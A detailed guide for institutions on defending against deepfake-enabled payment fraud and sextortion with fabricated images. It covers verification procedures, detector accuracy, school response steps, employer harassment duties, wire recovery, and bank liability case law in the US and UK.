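Cutting waivers from 20% to 5% stops 150 more frauds in every 1,000, while making every check twice as good stops about one more. The waiver rate may be higher for frauds than for genuine requests, because attackers often imitate the person who can waive the check. For example, if the chief executive can skip a check by asking, an attacker with a copy of the chief executive's voice can too.

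The safest rule is that nobody can use a telephone call, message or video call to waive a check. Emergencies need a faster procedure that still includes a call-back, for example to a finance manager who is on call at night. Anyone who uses the faster procedure should record the reason the same day, and somebody outside the finance department should read those records.

A demand for secrecy can lead staff to skip the usual checks. A caller like the supposed lawyers in the New York case might claim that legal privilege forbids any discussion of the deal. Privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients from disclosure in legal proceedings. It does not prevent employees from asking their employer, who is the client, whether an instruction is real. The hospital can counter this claim by naming two people, perhaps its general counsel and its head of audit, with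 whom staff may discuss any payment, however confidential.

Managers also skip checks because they assume someone else has done them. J.P. Morgan gives the example of a company that dismisses its bank's warning because its procedure requires call-backs, then learns that a junior employee bypassed it. When a bank queries a payment, the person who answers should ask the employee which number they rang and who picked up.

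### Protecting staff who refuse an executive

A clerk who insists on checking an executive's urgent request takes a personal risk to protect the institution's money. Almost all such requests are genuine. If one in 200 is fraudulent, a clerk who checks them all will inconvenience a real executive 199 times for each fraud prevented. An executive may hold this against the clerk when promotions are decided. If the rules only permit call-backs, the clerk must decide each time whether to take that risk.

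General employment law may do little to protect a clerk who delays a payment to check it, because whistleblowing laws mostly cover people who report wrongdoing. An employer could even treat the delay as disobedience. The institution therefore needs a written rule, signed by the chief executive, that staff must refuse any payment or reset until they have completed the checks, and that nobody may punish them for the delay, even if the institution loses a deal.

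The rule should also apply to executives. An executive who presses an employee to skip a check should have to explain this to the board, because otherwise nobody enforces the promise made to the employee. This advice is untested, but a chief executive who publicly thanks a clerk for hanging up on them will probably persuade more staff than the written policy does.

### What automated detectors can add

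Detection software looks for traces that generators leave in sound or images. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reports that one detector scored around 99% on two controlled collections of deepfakes but about 80% on a collection gathered from the internet.

Fakes from the newest generators are even harder to detect. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine academic detectors on 271 real videos of people speaking and 2,420 synthetic ones from seven recent generators. Its main measure is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real video, so 50% is no better than guessing. It also reports the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real videos it wrongly flags.

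| Detector | Score on an older test | Score on the new videos | Missed fakes and false alarms on the new videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenD-PE | 89.9% | 69.7% | 35.9% each |
| DFD-HR | 81.6% | 63.5% | 40.7% each |
| PwTF-DVD | 92.3% | 63.1% | 41.0% each |
| DFD-FCG | 94.3% | 49.8% | 49.9% each |
| Effort | 78.7% | 44.0% | 55.7% each |

GenD-PE was the best of the nine, but at that setting it would miss more than a third of the fakes and flag more than a third of the real speakers as fake. Performance also depended heavily on which generator made the video. PwTF-DVD scored 92.9% on one mode of Alibaba's Wan 2.2 but only 26.7% on Google's Veo 3.1, so it usually rated Veo's fakes as more genuine than real people. A buyer who doesn't know which generator an attacker will use can't tell which score to expect.

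Newer training data can help. When Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on videos from one recent generator, its score rose from 76.6% to 95.6% on Veo but barely changed on Kling, another commercial generator. Training on a different generator's videos lowered the average score. The original detectors were all trained on a collection published in 2019, so a frequently updated product could do considerably better than the detectors in the table.

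The test used silent five-second clips. A live call gives a detector more material, including sound, but also brings compression and poor connections. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises a benchmark showing that simple changes in quality defeat most open-source detectors. It also reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024.

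Even 90% accuracy would cause problems in practice. Suppose the hospital screens 10,000 outside calls a month, one of which uses a cloned voice, and the detector is right about 90% of both real and fake voices. It will probably catch the clone, but it will also flag about 1,000 genuine callers, and staff would soon ignore the warnings. The hospital could screen only calls that ask for money or access, but those need a call-back anyway. A warning is a good reason for staff to make an extra check, but they should still make every check the rules require when the detector flags nothing.

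False alarms do more harm when the person flagged is a job applicant. Lee warns that face-recognition and liveness tools have documented risks of bias, and cites the US Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The chain's surveillance system falsely flagged people, especially women and people of colour. Its supplier had disclaimed any warranty of accuracy, but this did not protect Rite Aid.

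Lee recommends testing such tools under the "four-fifths rule", by which American regulators look for a group whose pass rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. He also calls a documented analysis an affirmative defence, which seems too strong for a rule of thumb. The rule can also miss large differences in error rates. If a tool passes 99% of genuine white applicants and 90% of genuine black applicants, the ratio is 91%, which is above the threshold, yet the tool wrongly flags genuine black applicants as fake ten times as often.

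An employer that uses a detector should therefore compare false alarms between groups and have a person review every alarm. It should offer another way to prove identity to applicants who are flagged or who can't complete a face or movement test because of a disability. Meeting every successful candidate in person avoids much of this trouble, as long as the employer doesn't reserve the meeting for people with foreign names.

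### A short test for an auditor

An auditor can find out in a day or two whether these checks exist outside the policy manual.

1. Choose 20 payments to new or changed accounts, at random from the past year. For each, ask who made the call-back, which number they rang, where they found it and whether the call came before the payment. Compare the answers with the telephone log.
2. Look at how long the second approver took. An approval eight seconds after the first is probably a reflex.
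3. Choose 20 password resets and ask how the help desk established who was calling. Include several for senior staff.
4. For the last five remote hires, ask who first met each one in person, and when.
5. Ask for the list of waivers. If nobody keeps one, ask three clerks separately what happens when the chief executive is in a hurry.
6. With the chief executive's agreement, have the chief executive ring a clerk and ask for a small payment without the usual checks. The clerk passes by refusing, and somebody should be ready to stop the payment if the clerk agrees.

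A random sample of 20 records is enough to reveal a common problem. If staff skip the checks on 20% of payments, the chance that the sample includes none of those payments is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. With ten records, it would be about 11%. An insurer that made call-backs a condition of cover may ask for the same records after a loss, when it is too late to create them.

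## Responding to extortion with fabricated sexual images

A teacher whom a stranger threatens with a fabricated sexual image needs her employer's help with the threat, which call-backs and second approvals do not provide. The law blog Workplace Privacy Report argues that far fewer organisations have prepared for such threats than for attacks on their computers.

### What fabrication changes

Older sextortion depended on a real image, which the victim had sent to someone or a thief had taken from a phone. An attacker who can fabricate images needs only an ordinary photograph, such as one from a staff page, so the victim need not have shared anything intimate. Official advice has been slow to adjust. The Singapore Police Force's *Police advisory on extortionary emails* (2024) warns about fabricated images but still advises people never to share provocative pictures of themselves. That advice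 would not have protected any recipients of the emails if, as the police believed, the attackers took their faces from public sources.

Someone targeted with a fabricated image can truthfully say it is fake, which helps a little. But people with real images to hide would say the same, and pupils who share the picture may not care whether it is real.

The demand can also go to almost anyone. Workplace Privacy Report describes a case from the Wall Street Journal in which someone using an unknown number added several relatives, including a teenager, to a group chat and posted what appeared to be AI-made explicit images of a family member. The British Department for Education's *Extortion via AI playbook* warns that a message may reach a school's social media accounts, staff, pupils, parents or governors. All of these people need to know whom to contact if they receive one, including outside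 working hours.

The teacher decides for herself how to respond when the criminal writes to her about her own image, but a head who receives a message about images of forty pupils has to decide for children who may not yet know the images exist.

### The known cases

In the clearest attack on an institution, blackmailers took pictures of children from a British secondary school's website, used AI to turn them into sexual images and sent these to the school, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Schools given advice on image safety to keep ahead of threat* (2026). They threatened to share the images more widely unless the school paid. Police called in the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet. Its analysts confirmed about 150 of the images as child sexual abuse material and made digital fingerprints of them, which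 technology companies can use to block copies. The school remains anonymous, and the centre's account omits the sum demanded and whether the school paid.

Such attacks on schools still seem rare. The centre said in May 2026 that they did not yet appear widespread, though child safety organisations thought it "only a matter of time" before more schools became targets. The law firm Browne Jacobson, which advises more than 1,300 British schools, told Schools Week (*More schools fear blackmail over pupil images posted online*) that many worried schools had contacted it with questions, but that it had not yet had to support one under threat. If every threatened client would have called the firm, the true rate was probably below one school in 400. This estimate is loose because some would have called only the police.

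In March and April 2024, more than 70 people in Singapore, including members of parliament, received extortion letters at their workplaces with manipulated pictures of themselves, according to Gutzy Asia's *Extortion letters hit over 70 people in Singapore, including politicians* (2024). One recipient lost S$20,000.

In November 2024, more than 100 people in over 30 Singapore government agencies received emails that each demanded 50,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Extortionary Emails with Deepfake Images Sent to the Public Service* (2024). The recipients included five Cabinet ministers, according to The Star's *Political office holders, govt agencies among over 100 victims of blackmail* (2024). Staff at public hospitals received similar emails, as did legislators in Hong Kong.

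The emails threatened to publish a compromising video and included what looked like a screenshot from it. The screenshots were identical except for the face, so there was probably no video. The faces seem to have come from open sources such as LinkedIn. Nobody had reported losing money by the time of the ministry's statement on 28 November, but that was only two days after the first emails arrived.

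Similar messages have continued on a smaller scale. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Harrassment Emails Involving Digitally Modified Images* (2026) describes at least three cases between March and mid-April 2026. The senders wrote to work addresses and threatened to post the images online and send them to the victim's workplace unless the victim responded. The advisory mentions no sum. The senders may have wanted a reply first because it would show who was frightened enough to negotiate.

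All these numbers depend on people coming forward, and someone who has paid to keep an image private has good reason not to.

### What to do, in order

Whoever the teacher tells should first make sure that she is safe and has someone with her. The FBI linked at least 20 suicides between October 2021 and March 2023 to sextortion of minors. Adults may be at less risk, but a manager should still ask her directly whether she is thinking of harming herself. She also needs to hear at once that she has done nothing wrong and that her job is safe. *Manage Employee Deepfake Risks* (Dunn, 2026) suggests that a single office coordinate the response, so that she does not have to describe the image to several departments. It also suggests offering more than one way to report, in case her supervisor is involved.

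The teacher should not reply or pay, because even a refusal confirms that somebody reads the address and is worried. She should save the evidence before blocking the sender. She should also change her passwords. The attacker probably didn't need to break into anything, but checking for a break-in takes only a few minutes.

**The school should preserve evidence without copying illegal images.** If the image shows an adult, the school should save the whole message, including the sender's address, the time and any payment details, and stop any automatic deletion. If it shows anyone under 18, saving a copy can be a crime, even if AI made the image.

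British guidance is inconsistent on whether schools should keep criminal images of children. The UK Online Harms Early Warning Working Group's *Protecting your setting's images from AI manipulation and abuse* advises schools to "retain and store securely" such images and ask the police what to do. The National Crime Agency's *Child sexual abuse material generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that a school's safeguarding lead must never copy, print, share, store or save them, because that is illegal. The agency's education programme is a member of the working group, so the conflict is probably a drafting error.

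A school can come close to following both by leaving the email where it arrived, locking the mailbox to everyone but the safeguarding lead, and writing down the sender's details by hand. It should then ring the police before doing anything else with the message. Nobody should forward it to the head, the IT department or a lawyer. Staff should not try to work out whether the image is AI-made, since the agency says that is not their job.

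Extortion is a crime whether or not the image is real, and it should be reported to the police. In Britain the number is 101, or 999 if someone is in immediate danger. American victims can also report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The Singapore police ask victims for a copy of the email, which is sensible if the image shows an adult but could be dangerous advice for a British school holding an image of a child.

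**Efforts to remove the images should begin even before anything appears online.** The school should take down the original photograph the same day. Adults can use StopNCII, a free service that accepts AI-made images and helps participating platforms block them. The employee has to open the case herself, so her employer can best help by giving her paid time and a private room. Since May 2026, US regulators have enforced a requirement that platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Dunn advises employers not to promise that an image will disappear from every site.

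The employee should have most of the say over who learns about the fabricated image of her, though a few people, such as whoever monitors the school's inbox, may need to know regardless. If the image shows a pupil, the school has to tell the pupil's parents and should check whether it must also notify the data protection regulator.

If the same threat has reached many people, a general announcement can weaken it. Singapore's ministry told the public that the emails were identical except for the face, so anyone who later received one of the pictures could recognise it. But an announcement about one teacher would make people look for the image. Dunn recommends having short statements ready that avoid repeating false details.

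**Supporting the victim at work.** Dunn suggests measures such as paid leave, a changed schedule, counselling and a safety plan. These should be optional, because the teacher might prefer to keep teaching. Staff who had to look at images of pupils may also need counselling.

The school must also avoid punishing her because of the image. If the extortionist carries out the threat by sending the image to the school as evidence of misconduct, the school may have to treat it as an allegation. *Suspected Deepfake Content* (2026), guidance for organisations that work with children, covers such allegations. Dunn warns that an employer who disciplines someone before checking whether the material is authentic may face claims for defamation or discrimination.

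| | Image of an adult | Image of anyone under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Save the message and all its details | Copy nothing, lock the mailbox and write down the details |
| Police | Report and provide a copy | Report and ask how to hand over the message |
| Removal | StopNCII, with support from Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline | Report Remove in Britain, or the American service Take It Down |
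| Who must know | Those the employee chooses, and those who have to act | Safeguarding lead, police and parents |

### Whether paying ever makes sense

Someone who pays gets only a criminal's promise to delete the image. That promise offers even less protection when the image is fabricated, because even a criminal who deletes the only copy can make another from the same photograph in minutes. The Department for Education warns schools that criminals may still use the content after a school meets their demands, and the Singapore police warn that compliance emboldens criminals to demand more.

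The working group points out that paying can also be illegal in some circumstances. For example, it can be illegal to pay someone under financial sanctions, and a school that sends cryptocurrency to a stranger cannot know who will receive it.

There is still a case for paying, because publication could do a child lasting harm and a criminal who hopes to be paid by other schools has some reason to keep a bargain. Suppose that blackmailers publish in 10% of cases when a school refuses and 6% when it pays. Paying £20,000 then reduces the chance of publication by four percentage points, at a cost of £500,000 for each publication prevented. Some parents would think that worth it. These rates are invented, and there seems to be no study comparing what happened to similar victims who paid and who refused.

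A better reason to refuse is that the threat in a mass email is fairly weak. Sending 100 copies of one email costs almost nothing, so at 50,000 USDT each the scheme makes a large profit if a single recipient pays. Publishing a fake of someone who ignored the email takes effort and brings in no money. This is less reassuring for the British school, where the criminals had already made about 150 images for one target and might have wanted to publish them to frighten the next.

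Refusing to pay also protects other people, because the scheme stops being worthwhile if nobody pays. That is a strong reason for an institution to adopt a policy of never paying, but refusing is a lot to ask of a frightened employee. If she has already paid, her employer should give her the same help and encourage her to tell the police, who may be able to trace the money.

### What an employer owes staff harassed by outsiders

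#### American discrimination law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of sex, which includes tolerating harassment severe or pervasive enough to make a workplace hostile. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *AI Deepfakes Spawn New Breed of Workplace Harassment Lawsuits* (2026) expect courts to apply the same test to deepfakes as to other harassment. One of them, Schwanda Rountree, said that the employer need not have created the deepfake, and that she would look at what the employer did once it knew about it.

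A lawsuit by Bree Smith, a former meteorologist at the Nashville station NewsChannel 5, comes closest to testing this. Scammers put her face on partly nude bodies and used the images to try to extort money from other people, according to CBS News' *Former TV meteorologist fights deepfakes after her image was doctored*. In October 2024 she received sexually suggestive AI-made images of herself by email and asked managers to involve the legal department. She alleges that a manager told her the law lagged behind the technology and urged her not to dwell on the images, according to HRD's *Nashville meteorologist claims Scripps ran sham probe, brushed off deepfakes*.

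Smith left the station in January 2025 and sued its owner, Scripps Media, in federal court on 29 December that year. She wants a jury trial and punitive damages, according to Nashville Scene. NewsChannel 5 strongly disagrees with her lawyers' account and plans to "aggressively defend" itself. As far as public reports show, the case was still undecided in late 2026.

Even a verdict might not settle what employers owe staff after a deepfake attack. Smith also alleges years of sexist remarks by a colleague, a biased investigation and retaliation, and calls the station's inaction over the deepfakes "the last straw". A jury could find for her on her other allegations alone.

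The law in Tennessee is also unusually unfavourable to this part of her claim. Under federal guidelines, an employer can be responsible for sexual harassment by outsiders if it knew or should have known about it and failed to act, depending partly on how much control it had over them. But in *Bivens v. Zep* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee rejected that approach and held that an employer is liable for a customer's harassment only if it wanted the harassment to happen or was substantially certain that it would. A manager who ignores a stranger's emails may be careless, but carelessness is not enough to make the employer liable under that test.

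Everywhere in the United States, the harassment must also be because of sex or another protected characteristic, which is hard to show when the extortionist is anonymous. Someone who sends the same threat to men and women may care only about money. A court might infer a sexual motive from the images, but an employer would have a reasonable argument against that inference.

Title VII applies much more readily if colleagues share the image. Schreiber's *When Social Media Posts Become Workplace Harassment* (2024) describes a federal appeals ruling that employers can be liable when employees share harassing content online and it affects the workplace. The employer can discipline a colleague who forwards the picture, even though it cannot discipline the extortionist. It can also block further emails while keeping a record of them, as Jackson Lewis recommends in *From Images to Liability*.

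#### The new British duty

Since 30 October 2026, employers in England, Wales and Scotland have had a wider duty on paper. The *Employment Rights Act 2025* forbids them to permit a third party to harass an employee. An employer permits harassment only if the harassment happens "in the course of" the employee's employment and the employer failed to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent it.

An anonymous extortionist counts as a third party, defined as anyone other than the employer and its employees. The victim brings the claim against her employer, so she does not need the extortionist's name. She also avoids the American argument about motive, because British law treats unwanted sexual conduct as harassment if it has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity or creating a degrading environment. A fabricated sexual image would very probably qualify even if the sender wanted only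 money.

It is less clear whether the harassment happens in the course of her employment. An email to the teacher's work address, with a photograph from the school website and a threat to write to her colleagues, is closely connected to her job, but a message to her personal phone with a picture from her holiday has very little connection to it. *Third party harassment*, from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, describes a third party as anyone a worker is in contact with through work, online or in person. Its examples are mostly customers, clients and people at events. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's announcement, *New action to tackle harassment at work* (2026), likewise mentions bus passengers, diners and shoppers.

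The victim also has to show that the employer missed a reasonable step. No school can stop a stranger from sending a first email, so a claim about that email alone would probably fail. The claim becomes much stronger if she reports the email, her manager dismisses the report and ten more arrive. Acas gives the example of a shop owner who tells threatened staff that abuse is part of the job, and thinks the owner is very unlikely to have taken all reasonable steps. The reply Smith alleges would be hard to defend under that standard.

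Employers have little detailed guidance so far. CIPD's *Sexual harassment and harassment at work* (2026), the human resources professional body's response to the equality regulator's draft guidance, asked for a case study on deepfakes. It also pointed out that the law leaves unclear how far the duty covers agency workers and volunteers, which matters to schools and charities. The regulator had not published its final guidance when the duty took effect.

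A careful employer can prepare by listing extortion in its harassment risk assessment, telling staff how to report a threat confidentially, and recording how it responded to each threat. These steps cost little enough that a tribunal could reasonably expect even a small school to take them.

### Taking photographs down

An institution can also make its photographs harder to misuse. The working group asks schools to consider whether they need pictures of children at all. If they do, it suggests photographing pupils from a distance or over the shoulder, leaving out full names, lowering the resolution and removing hidden data such as location. It also recommends carrying out regular audits, renewing consent and removing pictures of former pupils. The Guardian's *UK schools should remove pupils’ online photos as AI blackmail threat grows* (2026) reports that child safety experts more bluntly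 recommend removing identifiable pictures or considering not using any.

Removing pupils' photos from its website may protect a school less than it seems to. If the site shows 400 recognisable pupils and the school removes 300 of them, a blackmailer can still make 150 images from the remaining 100, so the school is almost as easy to blackmail as before. The benefit to each of the 300 children is much clearer, because a criminal who relies on that website can no longer use their faces.

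Removal also does nothing about copies that criminals, web archives or parents have already made. Those copies matter less over time, because children's faces change quickly and a secondary school will have an almost entirely new set of pupils within five or six years. A teacher who stays for twenty years benefits less from a late removal.

A school that stops publishing recognisable pictures of its pupils mainly loses publicity and pride. A small school competing for pupils wants to show happy children, and the children may enjoy seeing themselves in the school play. Claire Archibald of Browne Jacobson told Schools Week that there should not be a "sweeping removal of all imagery", but that schools should think about why they use each picture. Cedars Upper School in Bedfordshire tends to photograph its younger pupils from behind or over the shoulder. A school can also keep recognisable pictures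 on a page that only parents can open, though any parent can still copy them.

A more serious objection is that removing pictures makes the targets withdraw from public life because of what criminals might do. In the IWF's experience, girls are usually the main victims of image abuse, so they would have the most reason to disappear from the website. A school can reduce this unfairness by applying the same rule to all its pupils and asking older ones what they want. Restricting children's pictures for years is harder to justify if nobody checks whether the threat is still serious.

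The case for removing adults' photographs is weaker. The Singapore emails seem to have used pictures from sites such as LinkedIn, so deleting staff pages would probably have prevented very few of them. Patients like to know what their doctor looks like, and a minister or television meteorologist cannot do the job without being seen. An employer should therefore let staff choose. If a worried teacher asks the school to take down her photograph, doing so takes almost no effort, and a school that refused would struggle to show that it had taken all reasonable steps.

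## Recovering stolen money and settling who bears the loss

The hospital's clerk paid £180,000 late on a Friday and discovered the fraud on Monday. If the payment left at 5pm and the clerk reached the chief executive at 9am, the thieves had 64 hours to move the money. FinCEN, the US Treasury office that asks foreign governments to stop stolen transfers, is most likely to succeed when someone reports the transfer to law enforcement within 72 hours (FinCEN, 2026). An American hospital that had wired the money abroad at the same time would have eight hours left to report it within that period.

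### The first hours

Whoever discovers the fraud should start these steps in order and hand the later ones to colleagues during the first call.

1. Ring the bank's fraud team on a number already on file. Ask for a recall, which is a request to the receiving bank to return the money, and for a stop on any other payment to the same account.
2. Ask which indemnity the receiving bank will want, and find someone senior to sign it. An indemnity, or "hold harmless letter", is a promise to cover that bank's losses if it returns the money and somebody else turns out to have a right to it.
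3. Report the crime. American victims use the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). In England, Wales and Northern Ireland the service is Report Fraud, and in Scotland victims ring the police on 101.
4. Preserve the messages, call logs, meeting recordings and payment approvals, and switch off automatic deletion. Staff should discuss the fraud by telephone or in person, since the attacker may be reading their email.
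5. Tell the insurer the same day, before admitting fault or agreeing a settlement with anyone.

The FBI warns that banks differ in how they help with recalls. A finance director can ask now for the bank's weekend fraud number and a blank copy of its indemnity form, which is much easier than finding them during a crisis.

The report to IC3 has to be complete. FinCEN needs the names and numbers of both accounts, both banks and their countries, the date, the currency, the amount and a summary of the fraud. If any of this is missing, the FBI may lose time sending a local office back to the victim for it, according to the bureau's *International Kill Chain Process*. Victims should also save the confirmation page, because they cannot reopen the form after closing it (DOJ, *Report Fraud to the FBI*, 2026).

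An official request to a bank can succeed after private ones have failed. In August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to someone posing as their lawyers. The buyers told their bank, and the real lawyers tried the receiving bank without success. The FBI's recovery team got an answer from the receiving bank only after the buyers complained to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The bank was holding the full amount.

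Small losses are worth reporting too. In 2019 the FBI's process for international transfers applied only to wires of at least $50,000, according to ALTA's *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019). The bureau now cites unspecified "established thresholds", but it asks victims to file a complaint whatever the amount. One complaint can also protect the next victim. In March 2025 a Missouri home buyer reported a fraudulent account, and the receiving bank froze it. In April an Oregon city government sent more than $6 million to the same account. That bank queried the payment, and the city's bank recalled it.

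Victims should ignore strangers who offer to get the money back for a fee. The FBI warns that criminals run such "recovery scams" against people they know have already lost money.

### How much comes back

The FBI's recovery team asked banks to freeze money in 3,900 incidents in 2025. The FBI's annual report gives the total losses, and its *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives the losses on transfers within the United States. The difference is the amount lost on transfers abroad.

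| Destination of the money | Incidents | Stolen | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the United States | 3,574 | $833m | $507m | 61% |
| Abroad | 326 | $331m | $172m | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,164m | $679m | 58% |

The 58% figure likely overstates a victim's chance of getting money back, because the FBI starts this process only for complaints that seem worth pursuing, and those probably include most of the ones filed quickly. The total frozen equals only 22% of the $3.05 billion that victims reported losing to business email compromise, and some of the frozen money came from other kinds of fraud.

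Freezing stolen money doesn't guarantee that the victim gets it back. Between January 2025 and April 2026, FinCEN helped stop $268.2 million abroad and recover $157.3 million, or about 59% of what it stopped. If the FBI's 52% freeze rate is typical of transfers abroad, a victim whose case qualifies can expect to recover about 31 cents on the dollar (0.52 × 0.59). The estimate is rough because the two agencies count different periods and some frozen money may still be returned.

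Neither agency breaks its results down by the hour, so outsiders can't tell how much money a second day's delay loses. The deadline exists because thieves pass money through a series of accounts, and every transfer adds another bank to persuade, perhaps in another country. The FBI will ask a second bank to freeze money that has moved on from the first, but it can't freeze money that has left the banking system. Fideuram's early alert saved more than half of its €95 million, which is encouraging but not typical.

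### Why an authorised payment is usually the payer's loss

Once the recall fails, most victims turn to their bank. Their claim is usually weak, because the bank followed its customer's instructions.

#### The American rules

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted, governs most business wire transfers. Under the version in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, a payment order counts as the customer's if the customer authorised it or is bound by it under the law of agency. Under this rule, a clerk whose job includes sending wires binds her employer when she sends one, even if a criminal lied to her about the reason.

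When a thief steals a password and sends the order himself, the customer may still bear the loss if it had agreed a security procedure with the bank, the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and the bank followed it in good faith. Judges decide what is reasonable by looking at the customer's size and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. If the customer turned down a reasonable procedure, chose a weaker one and agreed in writing to accept the consequences, the law treats the weaker one as reasonable. A company that refuses dual approval because it is inconvenient may therefore be giving up a later claim.

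A Michigan case from July 2026 shows how hard these claims are to win. Someone posing as a fraud officer at Fifth Third Bank obtained login details and administrative access from Hegira Health. Baird Holm's *Bank Frauds and Fallout* (2026) describes this as one of the most common such scams, in which the caller also fakes the bank's telephone number. Somebody then changed Hegira's settings from dual approval to single approval, and the bank sent 14 wires totalling about $2.09 million to recipients who shared one Miami address.

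In a $2 million wire fraud suit, Hegira argued that its bank's fraud software should have caught the fraud. The judge dismissed the claim because Hegira had not alleged that the two sides agreed to use that software as a security procedure (ABA Banking Journal, *Eastern District of Michigan dismisses $2 million wire fraud suit*, 2026). An institution that expects its bank to hold suspicious payments should get that requirement written into their agreement. It should also ask for a term requiring the bank to call a named person before anyone can switch off dual approval.

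No court appears to have ruled on a payment made because of a deepfake. *Hegira* is the nearest decision from 2026, and nothing in the published account suggests that it involved a cloned voice. If a clerk is deceived into authorising a payment, the use of a cloned voice would probably not change who bears the loss, because the reason for an authorised payment is already irrelevant under Article 4A.

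A voice clone could matter a great deal if a thief used it to phone the bank and order the payment directly. The customer would not have authorised that payment, and a judge would have to decide whether recognising customers by voice was a reasonable security procedure in 2026. I doubt that it would be. Article 4A also protects a customer who can prove that the thief did not get the means of beating the procedure from the customer's staff or from a source the customer controlled. The bank might reply that the customer had put its chief executive's voice on its own website.

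#### The bank that receives the money

Studco Building Systems, a metal fabricator, tried to recover stolen money by suing 1st Advantage, the credit union that received it. In 2018 Studco received emails that appeared to come from its supplier Olympic Steel and gave new bank details. Studco did not check the emails, despite their poor grammar and inconsistent telephone numbers. It made four payments totalling more than $550,000 to an account at 1st Advantage. The account belonged to someone the criminals had also deceived.

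Studco had named Olympic Steel as the payee, which did not match the name on the account. The credit union's software generated a warning about the mismatch, but it generated hundreds or thousands of warnings every day and nobody read them. A trial judge ruled for Studco because the credit union would have found the mismatch if it had taken proper care.

A federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2025. Hardy, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge*, explain that a receiving bank may rely on the account number alone unless an individual employee actually knows that the name and number don't match. It isn't enough that an employee should have known, or that several employees together had the information to detect the mismatch. The court reasoned that automatic processing keeps payments efficient,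 and that whoever dealt directly with the scammer should bear the loss. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in October 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling*, 2025).

This gives banks an odd incentive to leave warnings unread, since they can be liable only if an employee reads them. It also gives victims a reason to contact the receiving bank at once. In a fraud with fifteen transfers, like Arup's, a call after the third could at least mean the bank is held to have known about the rest. One judge in *Studco* thought the credit union might have had actual knowledge before the last two payments. He still agreed with the result, because he thought a victim must claim against its own bank, which can then pursue the receiving bank.

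#### The British rule

British courts start from the same position. In 2018 criminals persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move £700,000 from her Barclays account to the United Arab Emirates. Barclays rang her before each of the two payments, and she confirmed both. She later argued that a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect a fraud must refuse to pay.

The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023) rejected this. A bank must promptly carry out a clear instruction from a customer whose account is in credit, unless the two have agreed otherwise, and it need not consider whether the payment is wise. Older cases do require banks to inquire when a customer's agent, such as a company director, seems to be stealing from the customer. The court explained that an agent has no authority to defraud the customer, so the instruction in those cases is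 not the customer's.

A company always gives its instructions through a person, so it might hope to use those older cases. The hospital probably couldn't, because its clerk was honest and was doing the job it had given her. The hospital would have a better argument if the only instruction to the bank had come from a finance officer who was working with the caller.

The Supreme Court let Philipp pursue one claim, that Barclays was too slow in trying to recall the money after learning of the fraud. It did not decide whether a bank owes such a duty, or whether a faster attempt would have worked. A victim should therefore record the exact time of its first call to the bank and the name of the person who answered. In 2025 the High Court refused to extend any such duty to the receiving bank when CCP Graduate School, a private college, sued Santander.

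### When two businesses are both deceived

If the victim owed the money to a real supplier, the supplier still expects to be paid. The victim may then have to pay twice, unless it can show that the supplier should bear some of the loss.

American courts often ask which side could best have prevented the fraud. The law firm Troutman traces this approach to *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment*, a 2015 decision by a federal judge in Florida. The judge borrowed from a rule about cheques, under which someone whose carelessness helps an impostor may have to share the loss.

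Arrow had agreed to buy twelve trucks for $570,000. Hackers got into email accounts on both sides and sent Arrow new payment instructions in the seller's name. Arrow wired the money to the criminals. The seller, which had not been paid, refused to hand over the trucks, and Arrow sued.

The judge could not blame either company for letting the hackers in, so the case depended on which company had the better chance to detect the fraud afterwards. Arrow had bought from this seller before and had already received the genuine instructions for this sale. The criminals' instructions gave a different payee, bank and location. The seller had no comparable warning, because the criminals' messages went to Arrow. A telephone call to the seller would have shown which instructions were genuine, and only Arrow had a reason to make it. Arrow therefore bore the whole $570,000 loss.

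In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford*, a hacker took over the seller's email account, changed its forwarding rules and diverted more than $700,000 that the buyer owed for twenty vehicles. The trial judge ordered the buyer to pay again, but an appeals court sent the case back because the seller might be partly responsible. It told the lower court to divide the loss if both had been careless. For example, if the seller were found 30% at fault for neglecting its email security, it would bear $210,000 of a $700,000 loss and the buyer would bear $490,000.

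In May 2025, a California court had to decide who should bear the loss of a stolen $475,000 legal settlement. Defence lawyers had wired the money to a criminal who used fake emails and a phone call to pose as the other side's lawyer. Business Law Today (2025) reports that the court left the loss with the paying side. The call did not need AI. A cloned voice would make such a call more persuasive, but it would be no better evidence of who was speaking.

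None of this would help the hospital recover its £180,000, because no real supplier was selling it a scanner. But it could easily matter to a hospital that pays a real supplier's invoice into a criminal's account.

### Refund schemes in four places

The Supreme Court said in *Philipp* that regulators, the government and Parliament should decide whether banks must refund deceived customers. Several governments have decided this question, mostly with households in mind.

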